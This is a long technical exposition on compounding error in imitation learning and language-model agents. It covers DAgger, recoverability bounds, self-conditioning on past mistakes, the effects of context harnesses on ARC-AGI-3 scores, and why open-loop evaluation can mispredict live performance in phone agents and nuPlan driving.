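Ross and colleagues found that collecting more demonstrations did not reduce compounding error in Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game. They trained a linear controller to steer a kart at fixed speed around a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. The controller received the screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels and adjusted the steering five times a second. When trained only on a human player's demonstrations, it kept falling off, and more laps by the human did not reduce the number of falls. Most of the laps were very similar and contained little about how to get back from the edge. Bagnell estimates the failure rate at about three to four per lap.

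Bagnell also rules out two other explanations, that the controller overfitted the training laps and that a linear controller was too simple for the track. The controller's errors on laps held back from training were about as small as on the training laps, and a controller of the same kind learned to stay on the track when it was trained on different data.

Ross and colleagues collected those data with a method that they called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

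1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the states and the expert's actions.
2. The learner then performs the task itself, and the experimenter records the states it reaches.
3. For each of these states, the expert gives the action it would have taken. These answers go into the dataset but do not affect the run.
4. The experimenter adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole dataset.
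5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the experimenter keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

If the kart drifts towards the edge in step 2, the dataset contains views from the edge and the human's steering corrections. With one lap of driving per round, the controller almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after 15. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually replaces the expert with a random mixture of learned policies, still produced about two falls per lap after 20 rounds.

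In the second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state and simulate the effects of its actions. It always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. A policy trained only on the expert's runs would often walk right up to an obstacle and get stuck, because it had no examples of what to do there. DAgger added these positions to the dataset once the policy got stuck in them. In stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, the resulting policy travelled 2,980 units on average. Letting the expert take some of the actions in the early rounds raised this slightly, to 3,030. Ross and colleagues suggest that the simpler version may have collected too many examples of Mario stuck in the same place.

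DAgger helps less when a program's output has less influence on its later inputs. Ross and colleagues also tested it on handwriting recognition, where the program reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous answer as a clue to the next letter. The program got 83.6% of letters right when it was trained with the correct previous letter as the clue, and 85.5% when it was trained with DAgger. A wrong answer changes the clue but not the image of the next letter, which makes up most of the input.

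### The recoverability condition

Ross and colleagues also proved that DAgger can replace the quadratic bound with a linear one. After enough rounds, at least one of its policies $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$C(\hat\pi)\le C(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ stands for a term that does not grow with $T$. The error rate $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest that any single policy of the available kind could achieve on the states from all $N$ rounds. Unlike $\varepsilon$, it therefore covers states that the learner brought about. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. The proof also requires a training algorithm whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy.

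The constant $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the expert's remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The performance difference lemma, this time with the learner as $\pi'$ and the expert as $\pi$, averages over the learner's states. An action adds to the cost only where the learner disagrees with the expert, and by at most $u$, so the extra cost is at most $u$ times the expected number of disagreements.

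The bound is useful only if the expert could have repaired the damage. If the expert needs only a few steps to get back on course, $u$ is small and does not depend on the length of the task. If the expert can't get back at all, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. Putting beef in the wrong kitchen cabinet is a recoverable mistake, but buying the wrong non-refundable plane ticket may not be, no matter how capable the agent that takes over is.

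Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define a similar quantity over all states and call it the recoverability parameter. It depends on the task and the expert, whereas the chance of recovery $r$ in the earlier calculation describes the learner. A checkpoint can have a low $r$ in a task where the expert would recover easily, as happened in the two games with controllers trained only on demonstrations. In such a task, training on the learner's own states can help. Developers can train language models this way too, though the effect depends on how they generate and score the training runs.

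### When plain imitation avoids quadratic growth

The quadratic bound led many researchers to conclude that learning from demonstrations alone, known as behaviour cloning, was fundamentally worse than methods such as DAgger. Foster and colleagues challenged this conclusion by asking how many complete demonstrations a learner needs to perform nearly as well as the expert, whereas the older bound takes the error rate per step as given. They analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which trains a policy to give high probability to the expert's actions and is also the standard loss for training language models to predict text.

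Their main result for an expert that always takes the same action in the same state is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the largest possible total reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could choose from. For endpoint success, $R$ is 1, and $J$ is the success rate as before. The length of the task does not appear in the formula. If the logarithm equals 50, then 10,000 demonstrations guarantee a success rate within four percentage points of the expert's, whether the task takes 50 steps or 500.

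The proof uses the probability $q$ that the learner and the expert disagree at least once during a run. If they never disagree, they get the same result, so the difference in reward is at most $Rq$. This probability is the same whether one follows the expert or the learner, because their runs are identical until the first disagreement. A bound on $q$ from the expert's runs alone therefore also holds for the learner's. In Janson's example $q$ is $T\varepsilon$, which is consistent with the older bound. Foster and colleagues show that training with the logarithmic loss reduces $q$ itself in proportion to $1/n$. The older analysis could guarantee this rate only for $\varepsilon$, and had to multiply by $T$ to bound $q$.

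For this result to hold, the learner must be able to represent the expert's policy, at least in the basic version of the theorem. It must also share its parameters across steps, as a language model does when it uses the same network for every decision. If the learner has a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the bound on the loss in endpoint success. If the agent can earn a reward at every step, $R$ can be as large as $T$. The bound then grows linearly with the length of the task when the learner shares parameters, and quadratically when it does not.

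An expert that chooses randomly among several good actions is harder to imitate. When only success at the end counts, the bound still does not depend on the task's length $T$, but it shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many. When every step is rewarded, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$. Foster and colleagues show that asking the expert questions during training cannot remove this growth in the worst case, although a condition similar to recoverability can reduce it to linear. Randomness in the expert probably matters for language agents, because people who demonstrate a task on a computer rarely do it exactly the same way twice.

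Foster and colleagues tested the prediction in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, where they could vary the number of steps. They trained an expert with reinforcement learning and trained imitators on different numbers of its runs. They scaled the reward so that its total did not depend on the number of steps. Longer tasks did not increase the gap between imitator and expert, and in the Atari game the gap shrank slightly. In small tests of text generation, performance also depended little on length, though the pattern was less clear.

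More demonstrations did not help in the racing game, which may seem to conflict with these findings. One likely reason is that a human's steering is not an exact linear function of a tiny screen image, so the learner could not represent the expert's policy. Ross and colleagues also used a different loss, fitting the steering by squared error. Bagnell considers it generally far too strict to assume that a learner can represent the expert's policy. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies imitation where this assumption fails, and credits interaction during training with enabling learners to recover from mistakes. Foster and colleagues accept that behaviour cloning can be unstable in practice and that interaction can help, but argue that existing theory is too coarse to explain when.

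Their result does not change the comparison between the two 99%-accurate checkpoints. The theorem's guarantee comes from making disagreements rare over a whole run. Its proof assumes that even one disagreement could lose the run's entire reward, so it does not account for how well an imitator recovers. If two checkpoints still make mistakes in a substantial share of their runs, their results can differ because one recovers better than the other.

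### Exponential growth in continuous control

In robotics, compounding error can be much worse than quadratic. A robot's actions are usually continuous quantities, such as the angle of a joint, and an imitator will almost never reproduce them exactly. Its actions therefore differ from the expert's in practically every run, so $q$ is close to 1 and the argument of Foster and colleagues gives no useful guarantee. The final error depends instead on whether small deviations grow or shrink. An initial error of one millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps if each step multiplies it by 1.1, but soon becomes negligible if each step multiplies it by 0.9.

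Simchowitz and colleagues proved in 2025 that exponential error growth can be unavoidable, even when the expert and the environment are both smooth and the expert corrects small disturbances. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) restates this result for two kinds of environment. The first kind is stable on its own, meaning that two runs with the same sequence of actions converge even if they start from slightly different states. In some of these environments, errors grow exponentially with the length of the task for every learning method that produces smooth policies of a common type, which respond only to the current state. The second kind is stable only with the expert's corrections. There, errors can grow exponentially with any method that learns from the expert's ordinary demonstrations.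 Both are worst-case results, so they don't imply that every robot task behaves this way.

Errors can grow exponentially even when the expert can correct disturbances, because the imitator is in control. If its corrections are slightly wrong, they can push the system further from the expert's path at each step. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with discrete settings such as language modelling, where errors grow polynomially or not at all. An agent that types commands can choose exactly the same action as the expert, so the exponential result does not directly apply to it.

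Zhang and colleagues prove that action chunking can prevent errors from growing exponentially in environments that are stable on their own. With action chunking, the policy predicts a sequence of several actions and carries them all out before it observes the state again. Less feedback can help because an imperfect policy can amplify its own errors each time it reacts to them. The policy does not react during a chunk, so if the chunk is long enough, the environment's stability reduces the deviation. If each step multiplies the deviation by some factor, chunking helps when that factor is above 1 with the policy's reactions and below 1 without them.

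Chunking is not enough if the system drifts away without corrections. For such systems, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations, which pushes it slightly off its usual path, and record how it gets back. This gives the imitator examples of corrections in the directions where errors would otherwise grow. DAgger provides similar examples, but in every round the expert has to say what it would do in the states a new policy reached. With added noise, the experimenter can collect all the data before training starts. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, enough noise improved performance about as much as more complex iterative methods did. In a humanoid robot simulation, DAgger sometimes did worse than added noise, because the learned policies performed so poorly that their runs provided less useful states.

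## When an agent's earlier mistakes are part of its input

If a robot's policy responds only to its current position, a robot that drifts off course and comes back is no worse off than one that never drifted. A language-model agent's state includes its history, so a mistake remains part of that state even after the agent corrects it. A mistake can therefore do harm even if it leaves the environment unchanged, as a failed command in ALFWorld does.

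Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how a failed command in the history affects six small language models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Among four candidate commands, the probability that a model would issue a particular wrong one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the transcript showed the command and its error message. The wording of the command accounted for 83% of the effect, so most of it remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message. Telling the models not to repeat the command did not help. Larger models may handle error messages much better, but the result shows that the text of a mistake in the history can be enough to make a model more likely to repeat it.

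### The constant-error model

The simplest model of a long task ignores the history. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$ and a single wrong step ruins the task, it succeeds after $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. The 50% horizon is the task length at which this probability falls to one half:

$$p^{H}=0.5\quad\Longrightarrow\quad H_{0.5}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

An agent with a per-step success rate of $p=0.99$ has a horizon (the task length it completes half the time) of about 69 steps, and one with $p=0.995$ has a horizon of about 138. On a 100-step task, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 61%. When $p$ is close to 1, the horizon is approximately $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this to argue that improvements that look negligible on short tests can greatly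 extend the tasks a model can complete.

The formula assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake and that its accuracy is the same at every step, whatever happened before. The previous section relaxed the first assumption. Sinha and colleagues tested the second on a task where every step is, in principle, equally easy.

### Accuracy over many turns

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running sum and reported the new total. The prompt supplied both the plan and the knowledge the task required. The main tests used four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion. These models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

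All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best one, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that share would not have fallen below half until turn 69. The first turn is the easiest, since the sum starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number. But the models were also nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. They had more trouble when they also had to keep track of a total.

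Sinha and colleagues also measured turn accuracy, the share of runs in which the model updates the total correctly in a given turn. A model whose last total was wrong still gets credit if it adds the right number to it, so an earlier mistake is not counted again. Turn accuracy still fell as the task went on. The longer input might have made the models less accurate, or the mistakes in that input might have caused new ones. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning.

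### Rewriting the history

Sinha and colleagues separated the two effects by replacing the model's past answers with invented ones in the same format. They chose what share of these answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The number of earlier turns was always the same, so any difference in accuracy came from the errors in the history.

Both effects appeared. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history was entirely correct, which suggests that the length of the input matters. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Length affected larger models much less. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Their accuracy still fell steadily as the share of errors rose, so greater size had not removed self-conditioning.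 Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Artificial errors may not affect a model in quite the same way as its own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct artificial errors and found that this skill carried over poorly to errors the models made themselves. The rewriting experiment is therefore good evidence that errors in the history matter, but weaker evidence of how much they matter in an ordinary run.

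Self-conditioning also cannot explain why Qwen3-32B so rarely got through 15 turns without a mistake. Until the first mistake, the history is clean, so the chance of a perfect run depends only on how accurate the model is with clean histories. Self-conditioning matters when a run can continue after a mistake and still be worth something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model errs in 1% of turns until its first mistake and in 5% afterwards. The expected number of mistakes in 100 turns is

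$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left[0.05-0.04\times0.99^{\,t-1}\right]\approx2.5,$$

compared with 1.0 if the error rate had stayed at 1%. The share of perfect runs is 37% in both cases. A benchmark that fails a run at its first error would give the two models the same score, while one that allows corrections could rank them far apart.

### Thinking models and shorter histories

Earlier mistakes had little effect on the Qwen3 models when Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking, which makes a model generate private reasoning before it answers. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may make the model think about each turn more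 independently. The experiment does not separate these explanations, because the Qwen3 thinking models had both features. Earlier mistakes still affected Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step at the user's request, so writing out steps was not enough on its own to prevent the effect.

Sinha and colleagues tried a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the input, on Gemma3-12B, a model without thinking. The model stayed accurate for longer with smaller windows. A smaller window removes old errors, but it also shortens the input, so the gain may come from both. The method suits this task because the model needs only the dictionary, the latest total and the next word. In the kitchen, an agent with a short window might lose the record of which cabinet it had put the beef in.

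### Which part of the task gets worse

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (October 2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 ledger records with thinking turned off and its own answers kept in the history. For each record, the model wrote how many records it had processed so far, copied a code in capitals and added two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of copying and adding. Serval scored the counter, the processing of the current record and the recognition of duplicates separately in 20 runs, which makes it easier to see what fails in a long run.

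The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Errors in copying the code or adding the numbers stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per step, although the data do not rule out a modest increase. Errors in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, counting each run only up to its first such error. This agrees with Sinha and colleagues that long runs get less accurate, but here only duplicate recognition clearly got worse. The model was no worse in the second half at recognizing codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier. The additional errors were missed duplicates of codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, and new codes wrongly reported as duplicates.

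Earlier mistakes are probably not the main cause. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, duplicate errors rose from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. These counts are small, but they are some evidence that having more to remember can reduce accuracy without any self-conditioning. The perfect counter is also consistent with the failing sum because, as Serval points out, the counter only goes up by one, whereas the sum needs a lookup and a two-digit addition every turn.

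The counter did depend on the history, however. Serval changed one of the model's past answers so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count came before each new record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in every run. Without the reminder, the model carried the old error forward but made no new ones. Turn accuracy would have marked every later count correct, because the model added one each time, while Serval's scoring marked them all wrong. An evaluator who wants to detect self-conditioning therefore has to distinguish new mistakes from old ones that are still in the total.

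### Newer models and more realistic tasks

The finding that thinking removes self-conditioning does not hold for every kind of task. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check these drafts and asked for a new solution. On 132 graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-32B scored 58% without a draft, 34% with one wrong draft and 23% with two. The strongest models lost much less. On 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, GPT-5 fell from 91% to 85% with one wrong draft, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. On most of the tests, telling the open-weight models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy.

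A wrong draft may be harder to ignore than a wrong running total because it contains a whole line of reasoning about the problem. Cheng and colleagues found that, in an arithmetic puzzle, solutions produced with a wrong draft in the input were closer in structure to that draft than solutions produced without one were. Most of the drafts in these tests came from a few selected models, but GPT-OSS-20B also became less accurate as it repeatedly revised its own answers. Taking a majority vote among its independent attempts, by contrast, made it more accurate.

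Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put a wrong answer into conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as the model's earlier reply or as a suggestion from the user, and left it uncorrected. Performance dropped by 38% on spatial-reasoning problems and 40% on coding problems. In smaller models, repeating wrong answers five times instead of once lowered performance by at least another 14%. As in the work by Cheng and colleagues, the wrong answer was to the same question the model then had to solve, so these experiments are more direct evidence that models get stuck on an error than that errors spread to new steps.

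Evidence from ordinary agent runs is less conclusive. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and looked for runs in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (questions for a general assistant) resembled self-conditioning. But an agent can also repeat a mistake because it never knew how to do that step. Separating the two causes would require changing the history and letting the agent continue, as in the running-sum experiment.

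### When a cleaner history makes things worse

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue after an agent's mistake. In one benchmark, the agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right entry for each slot. They took 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value, restored the environment exactly as it was at that point, and let a model continue from several versions of the history. They measured recovery as the share of the next few unfilled or wrong slots that held the correct value at the end.

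With the original history, recovery was 50%. When the experimenters rewrote it to show the agent entering the correct value, recovery fell to 44%, even though the agent could now copy that value. When they instead left the mistake visible and added a note with the correct value, recovery was 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length with no useful content. The rewritten history may have made the slot look finished, so the model was less likely to go back to it. Pakhomov and colleagues leave open whether the models gave the note more weight because it came as a user message. Other models had written these histories, which may also have affected the results.

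In the running-sum task, a clean history was also accurate, because there was no separate environment to contradict it. But an agent's history is also its evidence about the environment. A second experiment, with simulated everyday apps, tested this by changing either the record or the environment after an agent had written to a database. When the write had not taken effect, agents completed 45% of tasks if a message reported failure and 28% if it reported success. When the write had taken effect, they completed 38% after a failure message and 49% after a success message.

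Deleting a mistake from an agent's input can make the agent more likely to repeat it, even if the environment is unchanged. When Gumaan removed the failed command and let the model try again, exact repeats became 2.6 times as common, because the model was back in the situation that had led to the command. Replacing the command with a short description of what had gone wrong worked better, and removed 76% of the increase in the tendency to repeat it.

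### Context management as part of what is measured

The harness determines which parts of the past a model sees at each step. It can keep the full history, drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary, and it can keep or discard the model's private reasoning. It can also add text, which sometimes hurts performance. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the previously perfect counter failed in all 20 runs.

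ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games, shows how much these choices can affect a score. The player gets no instructions, has to work out the rules and the goal, and is scored on how efficiently it uses its actions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model under two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

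The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The 62.7% came from the highest setting, "max", and the 99.9% from "high". ARC Prize's results allow comparisons at the same setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
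| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness changes the score by 36 points at "max" effort and 45 at "high". These runs do not show how much of the difference comes from keeping the reasoning and how much from compaction, since the Provider Adapter harness does both. They also do not measure self-conditioning, because nobody varied the number of mistakes in the history.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar test with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran this test on its own model, and it too changed both settings together. Dropping old turns had helped Gemma3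 with the running sum, where the latest total was enough. In a game where the model has to discover the rules, the oldest messages may contain what it learned about them.

News reports compared GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard harness, so both the model and the harness differed. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

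Using the same harness for both models makes a comparison fair, but the size of the gap can still depend on the harness. Under the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 45 points more at "max" effort than at "low". Under the Provider Adapter harness, the difference was less than one point, partly because scores near 100% leave little room for improvement. The gap between an SFT and an RL checkpoint could change in the same way, so evaluators who report it should also report which parts of its own history were in each checkpoint's input.

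## Why accuracy on recorded states can mispredict success in live runs

Open-loop evaluation gives both checkpoints the same recorded states, which removes differences in history. It also takes far fewer resources than running agents live. But the checkpoint that scores higher on recorded states can be the worse agent in live runs. In one driving benchmark, the planner that best predicted a human driver's path was among the worst when it had to steer.

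### What an open-loop score averages over

An open-loop test uses recordings of completed tasks. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes a version for phone agents. At each step of a recorded run, the model receives a history rebuilt from that run and predicts one action, which the evaluator compares with the recorded one. The test then continues from the next recorded step, whatever the model predicted. If the model predicts a tap on the wrong icon at step 3, at step 4 it still receives the screen that the right icon opened and a history that contains the right tap.

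A formal definition of this score comes from Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, a method for training agents that operate phones and websites. Let $\mu$ be whoever made the recordings, $d_\mu(s)$ the share of recorded steps that are in state $s$, and $\tilde a(s)$ the recorded action there. The open-loop score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$M(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\mu}\left[\pi(\tilde a(s)\mid s)\right],$$

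the probability that $\pi$ chooses the recorded action, averaged over the recorder's states. If the recorder is an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, $M$ is simply $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the bounds on compounding error, so a high score can go with very poor live performance.

Some open-loop benchmarks also report a "task success rate", the share of recordings in which the model got every step right. The model never carries out a task, so this rate does not measure endpoint success. *UItron* (2025) compared it with live success on similar tasks in Chinese phone apps and found that live success was consistently higher. One wrong step fails a recorded task, but a live agent can notice that it is on the wrong screen and go back. An open-loop score can therefore be too low as well as too high, and it can rank models in the wrong order when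 the size of this error differs between them.

### States that are missing from the recordings

A model that would put raw beef in a cabinet loses credit for one wrong action when it is tested on recorded states. If the recordings contain no kitchen with raw beef in a cabinet, the test does not measure whether the model could find the beef again.

Two models that differ only in how well they recover from mistakes get the same score on recorded states, even if their success rates in live runs are far apart. The recorded history also contains none of the model's own mistakes, so the test doesn't measure any tendency to repeat them.

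### Valid actions that count as wrong

Most tasks allow more than one good next step. *OpenCUA* (2025), which presents a family of open computer-use models, describes an agent that had to reopen the last closed browser tab. In some runs it pressed Ctrl+Shift+T, and in others it used the history menu. If the recording contains the keyboard shortcut and the test accepts only that, using the menu counts as an error. Yang and colleagues call this partial verifiability, meaning that a match shows an action was valid but a mismatch does not show it was invalid.

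A small invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose that half the steps in a task have two equally good actions and the other half have one. Model A chooses a valid action 90% of the time and, where there are two, picks each equally often. Model B chooses a valid action only 80% of the time, but always picks the one the recorder preferred. Their open-loop scores are

$$M(A)=0.9\times(0.5+0.5\times0.5)=67.5\%,\qquad M(B)=80\%.$$

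If a task takes ten valid actions in a row, A succeeds in 35% of live runs and B in 11%.

This mismatch probably matters when comparing SFT and RL checkpoints. Imitation teaches a model which of several good actions the demonstrators preferred. Reinforcement learning on task success doesn't reward those preferences, so an RL checkpoint can lose accuracy on recorded states by finding other ways to complete the task that work just as well.

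Yang and colleagues tested models on recorded phone tasks with two kinds of instruction, one that states only the overall goal and one that describes the next operation. GPT-5, paired with a second model that locates buttons on the screen, matched the recording in 61.3% of cases with the first kind and 86.2% with the second. The detailed instruction settles which route to take, so the 25-point difference includes valid alternative routes that counted as mismatches as well as real planning mistakes, and the two scores do not show how much is due to each. The recordings can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues corrected errors in roughly 20% of the action types and coordinates in the original dataset, AndroidControl, before running the test.

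Some benchmarks accept more than one correct action at a step. *AndroidLens* (2025) counts a step as correct if it agrees with any of several valid recorded paths, and *OpenCUA*'s benchmark lists several acceptable actions for each step. *ElderBench* (2026) merges several people's recordings of a task into a graph, in which each node is a screen and each connection is an action that someone took. An agent succeeds if its actions lead to the final node and it then declares the task finished. The agent's choices affect which recorded screen comes next, so the test is partly closed-loop. But the graph contains only the routes that people took, so it has no screen to show after a mistake that none of them made.

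### Mistakes that differ in cost

Step accuracy also gives every step the same weight. In the kitchen, opening an empty drawer uses up one of 50 actions, while putting the beef on the wrong table and stopping there fails the task. *OpenCUA* reports that otherwise correct runs failed because the agent forgot to click "Save" in a settings menu. In a 20-step task, a model that missed only that click would match 95% of the recorded actions and still fail.

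An agent can also get many recorded steps right without ever stopping at the right time. In *OpenCUA*'s benchmark, ending the task accounts for about 8% of the recorded actions, and a model gets credit for it only if it stops at exactly the right step. Aguvis-7B never did, yet its overall step accuracy was 52.4%. Under a rule like the one in *ElderBench*, an agent that never declares a task finished would have a success rate of zero.

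The performance difference lemma gives the weights that an open-loop score would need. With the recorder as $\pi'$ and the tested model as $\pi$, the lemma averages over the recorder's states, as $M$ does. Recorded states are therefore enough, in principle, to calculate exactly how far the model falls short of the recorder, provided each recorded action is weighted by $A^{\pi}$, the amount by which it would raise the model's chance of finishing the task. This weight depends on what the model would do for the rest of the run, including after its own mistakes, and an evaluator normally has to let the model continue live to find out. Step accuracy instead applies the same penalty to every mismatch.

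### A guarantee and its conditions

Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on live success that shows what has to hold for an open-loop score to be informative. Let $\bar\eta_\pi$ be the average probability, over recorded states, that the model chooses a valid action other than the recorded one. Let $C(\pi)$ be the largest ratio, over all states and steps, between how often the model is in a state at that step and how often the state occurs in the recordings. With a limit of $H$ actions,

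$$J(\pi)\ge 1-H\cdot C(\pi)\cdot\left(1-M(\pi)-\bar\eta_\pi\right).$$

The expression in brackets is the probability of an invalid action on recorded states. On the model's own states, that probability is at most $C(\pi)$ times as high. Multiplying this bound by $H$ gives an upper limit on the probability that a run contains any invalid action. The proof assumes that every failed run contains at least one.

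If a model chooses an invalid action in 1% of recorded states and has 20 steps, the bound guarantees 80% success when $C(\pi)=1$ and nothing when $C(\pi)=5$. The ratio $C(\pi)$ is finite only if the recordings include every state the model can reach. If a language agent's state includes its history, a single unrecorded action breaks this condition, so the bound will rarely give a usable number.

Two models with the same $M$ can have different values of $C$ and $\bar\eta$, so equal scores can be misleading. Yang and colleagues use this to argue for a penalty during reinforcement learning that keeps the new policy close to the SFT checkpoint it started from. The penalty limits how far $C$ and $\bar\eta$ can move, which should make open-loop scores a better guide to success in live runs.

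### Human forecasts and actual driving in nuPlan

In self-driving research, the two kinds of test can be seen to disagree. nuPlan is a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, and it tests planners, the programs that decide where a car should go next. In its open-loop test, the simulator replays a recorded scene and scores how closely the planner predicts the human driver's path over the next eight seconds. In its closed-loop tests, the planner drives the simulated car for 15 seconds, while the other cars either repeat their recorded movements or react to traffic. The closed-loop score covers progress, comfort, speed and distance from other vehicles, and a collision that is the planner's fault usually reduces it to zero.

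Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran planners of both kinds on 1,118 scenarios. All scores are out of 100:

| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
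| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, learned forecast | 84 | 93 | 92 |

IDM, a formula more than twenty years old, had the lowest open-loop score but drove better than every learned planner. It keeps the car on the centre line of its lane and sets the speed from a target speed and the distance to the car ahead. PDM-Closed uses the same formula to propose 15 paths, simulates each and picks the best. Its lead over IDM may come partly from its rule for scoring paths, which is very close to nuPlan's own. IDM has no such rule, so this can't explain IDM's lead over the learned planners.

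PDM-Open, which predicted the human path best, is a small neural network that receives only the centre line and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other vehicles. It hardly needs that information on recorded scenes, because the car's recent motion already reflects how the human driver reacted to those vehicles.

One scenario shows how this reversal happens. IDM chose a different lane from the human, so its forecast was far from the recorded path and its open-loop score was low, but it stayed on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane, but after half a second of driving it was extrapolating its own small errors, and it eventually left the road. The open-loop test penalised IDM for a harmless choice of lane and did not include the off-centre positions in which PDM-Open failed.

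Dauner and colleagues also tested a version of PDM-Open that did not use the centre line. Adding the car's past motion to its input raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered the closed-loop score in reacting traffic from 51 to 38. In a recording, the past motion comes from a competent human driver, but in live driving it comes from the planner itself and includes its errors.

Part of the reversal comes from the two tests scoring different parts of the planner's output, rather than from a shift in states. The open-loop test scores an eight-second forecast, but in the closed-loop test the simulated car follows only the first two seconds of each plan before it gets a new one. PDM-Hybrid keeps those two seconds from PDM-Closed and adds a learned correction to the rest. This doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing the driving, so PDM-Closed's low score came mostly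 from the part of its forecast that the car never followed. When the correction was applied from the start of the plan, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the closed-loop score in traffic that reacts to the car fell from 92 to 58.

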